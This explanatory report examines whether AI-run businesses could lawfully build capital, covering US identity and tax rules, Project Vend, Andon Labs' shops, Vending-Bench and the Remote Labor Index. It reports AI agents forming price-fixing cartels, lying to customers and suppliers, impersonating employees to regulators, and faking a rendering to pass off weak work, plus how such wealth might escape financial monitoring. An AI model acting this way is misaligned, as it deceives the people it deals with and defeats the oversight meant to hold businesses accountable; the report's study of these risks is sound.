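# Lawful commerce as a route for AI systems to accumulate capital

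## What a business needs before it can earn and keep money

In an AI-operated business, an AI system makes the daily decisions, whoever legally owns the business. Such a business might sell goods, take freelance jobs or trade on markets, all without breaking the law. Lawyers and people who study AI risk are interested in whether these businesses could build up large resources through lawful commerce alone, without triggering financial monitoring controls.

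The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman described an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a bank account) that would turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Gillian Hadfield's *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024) lists what the agent would need: control over a bank account, the capacity to enter contracts, an online storefront, a commercial reputation and perhaps some human workers. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary on state laws, warns that a highly capable AI system might use property, contracts and companies to gather wealth or political influence at everyone else's expense, and that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without any legal status.

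Optimists expect that wealth AI systems earn lawfully would be visible, because it would sit in registered companies and named accounts. Governments could then tax and regulate it like other business wealth.

Pessimists expect the same wealth to grow unnoticed in ordinary markets, because an AI-run shop that pays its bills looks like any other shop. Nobody would have a reason to investigate until the sums were large.

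### One dollar, from sale to reinvestment

Suppose a small online shop in the United States sells stickers. An AI agent picks the designs, sets the prices and writes to customers. The shop belongs to a limited liability company (LLC), a US form of company whose owners are called members. A customer pays one dollar for a sticker.

The sticker sale is a contract, and a contract needs parties. US law has long allowed for contracts made by programs. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states to enact, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without human review. One example in its commentary is a bookseller whose website takes and confirms an order. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, one state's enacted version of the relevant section,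 provides that two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. The sticker sale is therefore valid even though no human at the shop knew of it. The contract is between the customer and the LLC, and the agent is not a party to it.

The business then needs an account to receive the money, and a bank checks a customer's identity before opening one. Banks and platforms call this process "know your customer" (KYC). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a human customer gives a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. A company gives its name, its place of business and its taxpayer number, and the bank can use documents such as certified articles of incorporation to confirm that the company exists. This rule requires the bank to look at the individuals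 with authority over the account only if these methods leave it unsure who its customer is. A bank that remains unsure may refuse the account, close it, or file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the confidential report that US financial institutions make when something looks linked to crime.

A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, requires the bank to identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company. The bank must also identify one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it, such as a chief executive or a managing member. Someone must fill this controlling role even if nobody owns 25 percent, so FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance for US bank examiners, counts between one and five such people for each company customer. Usually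 the person who opens the account can certify the names. The bank must verify that these people are who they claim to be, but it may take the customer's word that they are the right people unless it knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on it. Online marketplaces and payment companies run their own checks on the sellers they serve.

The company had to exist before any of this. To start a business in the US, as Hadfield describes it, someone registers with a state's secretary of state and supplies a unique legal name, a physical address and the name of a person whom others can sue if the business breaks the rules. The LLC also needed a tax number, and this step most explicitly requires a human being. The *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) from the IRS, the US tax authority, require every applicant other than a government entity to name a "responsible party", who must be a natural person.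 The IRS defines this as someone whose control over the company's funds, or entitlement to them, lets that person in practice direct the company and dispose of its assets. The company has 60 days to report a change of responsible party.

These requirements are strict but not very hard to meet. A foreigner who has no US tax number and cannot get one can still be the responsible party by writing "foreign" on the form where the number would go. The IRS issues at most one company number per responsible party per day, so one willing human could still be the responsible party for several hundred new companies a year.

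Suppose thirty cents of the dollar remain after paying the supplier and the fees. If the LLC has a single member and has made no special election, the IRS does not treat it as separate from its owner, and the thirty cents go on the owner's tax return. A human owner would owe tax on that money even if they never looked at the shop's books that year. An LLC with two or more members is taxed as a partnership by default. Either kind can choose to be taxed as a corporation instead, in which case it files a corporate return.

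The LLC can spend what is left after tax on more stock, advertising or computing time. Each purchase is a contract in the LLC's name, paid from the same account, and none requires a new human name. Even a second account at the same bank may not require one. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that oversees rules against money laundering, relaxed the rule on this in February 2026. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) lists the three occasions when a bank must still ask about the people behind a company: when the company first opens an account there, when new facts cast doubt on what the bank was told, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. FinCEN thought the change unlikely to undermine the system, according to a notice by the SBA Office of Advocacy, the small-business advocate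 within the federal government. That is probably right for ordinary firms, but it means banks ask about people mostly at the start of a company's life, when it has no money, and growth alone does not require them to ask again.

### Operating and owning

The agent in the sticker shop can move all of the LLC's money but owns none of it. Only a legal person can own something, meaning a bearer of rights and duties who can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. A legal commentary on Mondaq about "agentic wallets", accounts from which an AI agent can spend, summarizes the current US position: "AI can manage assets but cannot own them."

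Since the agent is not a legal person, its acts have to count as someone else's, which lawyers call attribution. An AI agent's accountable principal is the person or legal entity on whose behalf it acts and who answers for what it does. In the sticker shop, this is the LLC. The official comments to the 1999 Act explain that a program is a tool with no will of its own, and that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results. They add that the rule prevents anyone from attributing a record or signature to the machine instead of to the person who operates or programs it.

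The same comments acknowledge that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and rewriting their own instructions. If that happens, the comments leave it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Several US states have since passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho was the first, in 2022, and North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have followed. Idaho's law also covers animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, recounts that the law's sponsor had warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. AI Frontiers points out that these laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose, and that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising any later.

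These laws also do not address whether AI agents, which are not legal persons, may run a corporation, which is one. House Bill 469, as introduced in the Ohio Legislature, would close this gap in that state by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. It would also bar them from holding title to property and attribute any assets an AI system generates to the person responsible for the system. Ohio was not among the four states with a law in force when AI Frontiers counted them in September 2026.

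Attribution is fairly solid for contracts, since counterparties and courts both want deals to hold, but it is harder for wrongs. Noam Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a start-up whose human founder gives a team of agents their first instructions and then does not oversee them. One agent scrapes websites and may breach their terms of service, and another writes glowing forecasts for investors that may amount to misrepresentation. It is unclear whether the founder is liable. The Mondaq commentary predicts that courts will treat whatever an agent does under a broad instruction such as "Maximize yield" much as if the user had done it. Hadfield is more doubtful, because the law mostly holds people responsible for what they should have foreseen, and an agent may do things that nobody could have foreseen.

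That dispute is about who pays for damage. It has less bearing on who owns the revenue of a business that does no damage. The company owns that revenue, whether the founder reads every report or none.

### Three arrangements

The owner of record is the person or entity that official papers name as owner, whether or not they make the decisions. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. If one woman owns a holding company that owns the sticker LLC, the holding company is the LLC's owner of record and she is its beneficial owner. Neither term describes who runs the shop from day to day, which can vary widely among AI-operated businesses with similar papers. Real and proposed cases fall into three arrangements.

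(a) A human owner sets the business's aims, reviews its results, can close it, and keeps the profit to spend or reinvest. In this case the AI system is equipment, though unusually versatile, and any money it makes belongs to the owner.

(b) A human or a company is the owner of record, but the AI system makes the decisions and nobody looks at them closely. Kolt's founder would be in this arrangement once he stopped reading what the agents sent him. He would have no paperwork to change or file. He could still empty the account, so it would still be truthful to name him to the IRS as the responsible party. A person who lends his name for a fee and has no power over the funds does not qualify. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* page says that a nominee, who acts "in name only", can never be the responsible party. Arrangement (b) therefore includes both inattentive owners, whose inattention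 breaks no rule, and figureheads, whose applications are false.

(c) No human owner exists. This could be a company that has lost its last member or never had one, or a pool of funds that software controls outside any company. Whether company law permits an ownerless company is a separate question. Even if it does, the company would have to name a human to get a US tax number and a controlling individual to open an ordinary bank account. An agent in this position would have to recruit such a person or use only payment rails (systems that move money between parties, such as card networks, bank transfer systems or blockchains) where nobody asks for one.

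### What the controls look for

Regulators made banks ask for names to combat financial crime and tax evasion, and AI played no part in that decision. Before FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) introduced the beneficial-owner rule, banks did not have to know which individuals owned or controlled their company customers. FinCEN objected that "criminals, kleptocrats, and others" could therefore use the financial system anonymously. It wanted to help investigators, make sanctions harder to evade and make taxes easier to collect. The sample notice that banks may show new customers says the identity check is meant to help fight money laundering and terrorism funding.

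The sticker shop has none of these. Its money comes from people who wanted stickers, its owner has a name and an address, and its tax return is correct. The owner can answer every other question truthfully without saying who makes the decisions. The closest requirement is the bank's demand for an individual with "significant responsibility" to direct the company, but a managing member has that responsibility because of his position, whether or not he exercises it. The IRS's definition likewise depends on what a person's control allows him to do, so an owner who holds the password and never logs in satisfies both. A bank that learned of the AI system would probably also lack grounds to question the certificate, since the names on it would still be right.

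Fewer places now hold those names. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, US companies were to report their beneficial owners to a FinCEN database. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule that ends this requirement for US companies and US persons, and a plan to delete what US persons had already filed. Foreign companies that register in the US must still report their foreign owners. The rule took effect on 14 August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). An investigator who wanted to know which human is behind the sticker shop would now have to ask its bank, the IRS or the state where it registered.

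## Running a shop: Project Vend and Vending-Bench

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic began Project Vend, an experiment that put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Its partner was Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for safety. The shop was a mini-fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout, and its customers were Anthropic's staff. Project Vend is a real counterpart to the sticker shop, and Anthropic recorded which jobs the agent did and which ones people had to do for it.

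Anthropic's report on the first phase of Project Vend covers about a month of trading. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model. Anthropic told it to act as the owner of a vending machine and make a profit, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers on the office Slack.

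Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge, nominally for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment. Customers paid through the payment app Venmo. Anthropic does not say who held the account, but legally it could not have been Claudius. In the second phase, Anthropic still gave the agent no way to pay, so it had to go through a human for every purchase. Project Vend is therefore a clear case of arrangement (a), with the owner in charge.

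The first phase lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist. The steepest fall in the shop's net value came from tungsten cubes, which one employee had requested as a joke and others then wanted. Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly every customer qualified for the 25 percent staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

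### Weeks without a loss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on phase two, describes a better business. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a customer database, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before it ordered. The shop gained a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London.

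Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic charts the profits but gives no total. In one message, an agent reported $408.75 of revenue that day and $2,649.20 so far towards a quarterly target of $15,000, though it miscalculated the amount remaining by $63.55. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales, before costs, of a little over $14,000 from the seven machines the company had by then installed at AI companies and similar firms.

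The message came from Seymour Cash, an agent that Anthropic had added to manage Claudius and stop it from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, and Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of Cash. Anthropic also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which helped more than adding a manager.

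Some of the improvement may have come from the customers. Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals, so the company handed control to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had not. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the newspaper's machine started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin after the reporters talked it into giving its stock away. The newspaper's test suggests that the profits depended on customers who had stopped trying to cheat. It is also valuable because Anthropic was reporting on its own product in both phases.

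### Onions and a security guard

The theory that AI businesses could grow rich lawfully assumes that they would obey the law, but Claudius and Cash came close to breaking it at least twice.

An engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Cash was enthusiastic and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the January price turned out higher or lower. The Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans this kind of contract. Neither agent noticed this until another employee told them, and Cash then cancelled the plan.

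When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and it dropped the idea when a colleague explained both problems.

Both cases look like ignorance, since the agents gained nothing by breaking these rules and backed down as soon as someone mentioned them. But someone had to mention them, and without the second employee, the company would have been party to an illegal contract. Its bank would have had no reason to notice, because the account would have shown only a small payment in January.

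### A shop and a café with real rent

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from running an office fridge shop to opening two businesses to the public. Andon Market, on an expensive shopping street in San Francisco, sells snacks, candles, books and games. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude.

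Luna did much of what a human manager would do. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, Luna found painters online, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also applied for a loan and interviewed job candidates, not always telling them that it was an AI. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks a human "Board" when it gets stuck.

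Luna has almost no legal role in the shop, though. Andon Labs is the tenant, obtained the permits and is the staff's legal employer. Anyone who wanted to tax, sue or close the shop would know to go to Andon Labs, as the optimists expect.

The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of Bloomberg's report in April. Luna estimated that it needed to earn around $500 a day to break even, which seems optimistic if it means sales, because rent alone is about $250 a day. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the *New York Times*, puts wages at $22 to $24 an hour, so one worker's eight-hour shift costs at least another $176. That would leave less than $75 for stock and everything else. Luna's scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for several days. In September, the local news site SFGATE found no customers there and reported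 that the business was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The founders told Observer that they wanted to find out what the agent can and cannot do, rather than to make a retail profit, so they have allowed choices that an ordinary owner would have stopped. A shop with high rent, shelves and shift workers is also about the hardest business to give to software. The losses are better evidence about shopkeeping than about commerce an agent can do entirely online, such as the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index.

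In August Luna became known for firing a worker, but it only recommended the dismissal, after repeated warnings, and humans reviewed it and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

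The second business is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, has managed human baristas since mid-April. UNB reported early sales of just over $5,700 and a budget of more than $21,000, much of it spent on set-up. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

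PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that within two weeks Mona had impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. This was the agent's most serious lapse, worse than the onion contract. An agent that does not know an obscure statute can learn it from a colleague, but officials who receive an email in an employee's name have no reason to suspect that the employee did not write it. The optimists' case depends on authorities knowing whom they are dealing with, and in Stockholm they did not, even though the owner was watching the business closely.

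### A simulated year of trading

Testing agents in real shops is slow, and each shop tests only one. Andon Labs therefore also runs a simulation, which has now tested more than sixty models on the same simulated year of business. The original, *Vending-Bench* (2025), gave an agent email, a search engine, a stock list and a cash balance, and used a second program to stand in for the physical work. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* adds problems the company had encountered with its real machines. Suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds.

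Each Vending-Bench run starts with $500 and one vending machine. The agent finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves goods from storage into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weekday, the season and the weather. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent doesn't pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance after one simulated year, averaged over several runs, and unsold stock doesn't count. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so an agent that loses track of its plans does badly.

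The top score rose quickly, from just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by late September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 and xAI's Grok 4.7 at $10,537. Newer models do not always earn more, and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor.

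Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites this figure to argue that even the best models capture a small fraction of what a skilled person could. Astra's score is about a quarter of it. The $63,000 is a calculation and no human has earned it in the simulation, so it may be too high or too low. A straight line through the record scores rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the record would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. But Astra beat Opus 5's record by more than $4,300 within about two months, well above that rate.

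### Cartels

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each agent is scored separately. An agent can make more money by undercutting its rivals or by agreeing with them to keep prices up. Such an agreement is price fixing, which breaks US antitrust law even if the competitors later cheat on it.

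Many of the agents made such agreements. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, Futurism reports, and congratulated itself on the result. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Inc. noted that the model lied to some customers about refunds.

In a July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 for bottles of drink that had cost them $1.50 each. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus matched the price, and Sol then complained to the simulation's management and asked it to punish Opus. Opus proposed or joined cartels in all six runs and broke eleven agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus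 also invented cheaper offers from rival suppliers to negotiate lower purchase prices. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus with $7,000 and Kimi with $3,200.

Models differ in how often they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in some of the company's other business simulations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Opus 4.8 was also less deceptive than earlier models and earned less.

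The September results do not clearly support the idea, suggested by that pairing, that honesty costs money. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 formed no cartels, and GPT-6 Sol still won three of the four arena games and posted the second-highest solo score to date. But none of the three was honest with suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier that found out could sue over some of this.

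### What the simulation leaves out

Andon Labs' researchers acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the benchmark provides anecdotes more than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Conduct in a simulation may not carry over to real business, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be scrupulous at work. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, replies that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has shown that current models do. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the results do not prove how the model would act in a live business.

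The live businesses provide no conclusive evidence on this. Claudius, Luna and Mona formed no known cartels, but they had no AI-run competitors nearby to form them with. Claudius also ran on older models than the ones that colluded in the arena, and humans approved its purchases.

The simulation also has no working authorities. Management accepted the agents' complaints in the July round but never intervened, so breaking the rules carried no penalty. A real cartel risks prosecution, which might deter an agent that weighs the consequences. The deterrent might be weak, though, because the cartel would be hard to detect. If two shops agree by email to charge $3 for water, both still receive ordinary payments from ordinary customers.

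The agent also starts with an account, so it never has to pass a bank's identity check or name a responsible party to the IRS. It runs a single machine, which limits how much it can sell. Turning $500 into $15,515 multiplies the starting money by 31, but the agent could not repeat that growth with the $15,515, because one machine cannot sell enough. Opus 5 planned to install a second machine, although the rules allowed only one. The Automaton project came closer to testing whether agents can grow by reinvesting, with agents that must pay for their own computing.

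The developers also have a stake in these results. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* notes that Andon Labs has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Its benchmark ranks these companies' products. Andon Labs has nevertheless published unflattering findings about Anthropic's, OpenAI's and xAI's models, so deliberate favouritism seems unlikely. Outsiders still rely mostly on the company's own account of how the agents behaved.

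### Bargaining with real belongings

The simulation's suppliers are also simulated, but in December 2025 Anthropic tested how well agents bargain over people's real possessions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods.

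In the only market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants did not know which model represented them.

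On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so using the stronger agent was worth roughly an eighth of the price to either side. Opus also closed about two more deals per person. In one case, the same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $38 when represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

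The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. Participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

This was a friendly market among volunteers at one company who were given money to spend, and Anthropic sells both models. Even so, the random assignment makes the price gap fairly convincing, and the gap fits the pessimists' expectation better than any result from the shops. An AI-operated business with a stronger model than its customers and suppliers could gain a couple of dollars on each small deal without lying or breaking any rule, and the other parties would rate the deals as fair.

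## Freelance work: the Remote Labor Index

An AI agent freelancing would avoid most of the problems Claudius and Luna had, because it would have no stock to price, no rent to pay and no shifts to schedule. A client would send it a brief and some files, and it would send back a logo, a floor plan or a spreadsheet. Its income would depend mostly on how often clients accepted the work.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) estimates how often they would. It is a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI systems. The benchmark, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), consists of 240 projects that human professionals had already finished. The researchers got most of them from freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, whom they paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Each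 project includes the brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and their own report of how long it took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000. The 240 projects were worth $143,991 in total.

An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the agent's automation rate. A real client might be easier to please because they would have no professional version to compare the work with. But the evaluators spent only 11 minutes on each comparison on average, and a client who used the work for a week could find faults that they missed.

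In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, a general-purpose system called Manus, produced work that passed evaluation on only 2.5 percent of projects, or 6 of the 240. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. Some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

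### The 2026 scores

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 percent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 6.3 percent. These were still the top three scores on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which leads Vending-Bench, came out later, so the best current agents may do better.

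Some of the improvement probably came from giving the agents more resources. The earlier agents could spend at most $30 on each project. The Center raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. It also gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center found that this reviewer improved the results, but it has not yet studied carefully how much the extra spending helped.

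The new agents' work could also look better than it was. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. Anyone who opened the model could see that the picture didn't match it.

An AI-operated business would need to catch such work before the client did, and AI reviewers are not yet good at this. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models' work. With newer models, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as human evaluators accepted. Even if the judge approved every project that humans accepted, about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it approved would be ones that humans rejected.

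### From acceptance to income

An agent's expected profit on each project it attempts is

profit = acceptance rate × price × (1 − platform fee) − computing cost.

An agent pays for computing whether or not the client accepts the work. Suppose an agent attempts all 240 RLI projects and spends its full computing budget on each, every accepted project pays $600 (the total value divided by 240), and the platform keeps 15 percent.

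| Model | Projects accepted | Income after the fee | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 38 | $19,380 | $36,000 | −$16,620 |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 | $10,200 | $12,000 | −$1,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | $7,650 | $12,000 | −$4,350 |

All three models lose money, and the most capable one loses the most. But the table overstates the costs, because the Center chose budgets that most projects would not use up. Fable 5 would break even if it spent an average of about $81 per project, a little over half its budget.

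The table probably overstates the income too. The six projects Manus completed successfully in 2025 were worth $1,720 in total, an average of $287, which is less than half the average for the whole set. If Fable 5's accepted projects were worth the same, it would have to keep its computing costs below $39 per project to break even.

A sensible business would choose which projects to attempt. Imagine an agent that takes only $200 jobs it is good at, such as cleaning up audio recordings. Clients accept 60 percent of its work, so it earns $102 per attempt on average after the fee. Each attempt costs $50, which leaves a profit of $52. Its prices are a third of those in the table, yet it makes money because it wastes less computing on work that nobody will buy. The agent would have to know which jobs suit it. Choosing short ones would not help, because the Center found that agents were no more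 successful on projects that took humans less time.

This example already counts rejected work as unpaid. Suppose that one in six clients who accept the work later finds a fault and gets a full refund, and that the platform also returns its fee. The share of attempts that earn money falls from 60 to 50 percent, and the average profit per attempt falls from $52 to $35. If bad reviews then force the agent to charge $150 instead of $200, a thousand attempts would earn a profit of $13,750, compared with $52,000 before the refunds and reviews.

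Reviews may count for slightly less than they used to. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to AI, freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8 percent less predictive of hiring after ChatGPT's release, while hourly rates became more predictive. This would help a new AI-operated seller with no history and low prices, but only a little, since the old signals kept most of their predictive value.

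Demand in those categories also fell by about 7 percent and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Rival agents, and clients with their own AI subscriptions, can also do the jobs that the audio agent does well, so competition would probably push its $200 price down even if its reviews were excellent.

### Passing a test and getting paid

Neither Manus nor Fable 5 was paid for its RLI work. Mazeika and colleagues calculated "dollars earned" by adding up what human professionals had charged for the projects an agent completed successfully.

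OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from earlier in 2025, also expresses its scores in real freelance prices, but produced a far larger figure. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it as more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. In some jobs the model writes code, from small bug fixes to features worth up to $32,000. In others it chooses the best of several proposals for solving a problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2 percent of the coding jobs and 44.9 percent of the choices, for estimated earnings of $403,000, compared with $1,280 for its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the RLI.

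The older model earned about 40 percent of the money in SWE-Lancer, while the newer one earned less than 1 percent in the RLI. One reason is that SWE-Lancer contains only software jobs, at which language models are unusually good, while the RLI includes architecture, animation and product design. The grading also differs. SWE-Lancer runs automated tests on the code and compares the model's choices of proposal with those of the original hiring managers. Code can pass every test and still be hard for the client to maintain, and picking a good proposal is much less work than carrying it out.

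Both tests also leave out much of what a freelancer does to get paid, such as finding the job, persuading the client and agreeing on a price. The RLI excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work such as search engine optimisation, where the client must wait to see results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, expect progress on the RLI to go along with real usefulness. But they caution that its tasks are so well-defined and self-contained that even a high score would not show that an agent could do a job from start to finish. Claudius got into trouble largely in conversation with customers, which the RLI does not test.

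### Who can sell on a marketplace

An agent that could do all this would still need a seller's account. Upwork asks new freelancers, and occasionally others, for government-issued photo ID. It may also ask for a short video call or a phone photo to confirm that the person on the document matches the profile picture. The name on the document must match the names on the freelancer's tax information and withdrawal method. A freelancer who does not complete a required check cannot bid for jobs or withdraw earnings, and in serious cases Upwork may return the money to clients.

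According to Upwork's *Form W-9*, freelancers who are US persons for tax purposes give a Social Security number or a company's tax number, and others file a different form. If a US freelancer gives no valid number, Upwork must withhold part of the earnings for the IRS. The sticker shop's LLC could therefore supply the tax number, but a person would still have to show their face.

These checks are stricter than the bank's in the sticker example, but they verify only who holds the account. The North Korean IT workers who sold real services under other people's identities got past similar checks. An honest owner with an AI agent would not even need to lie about their identity.

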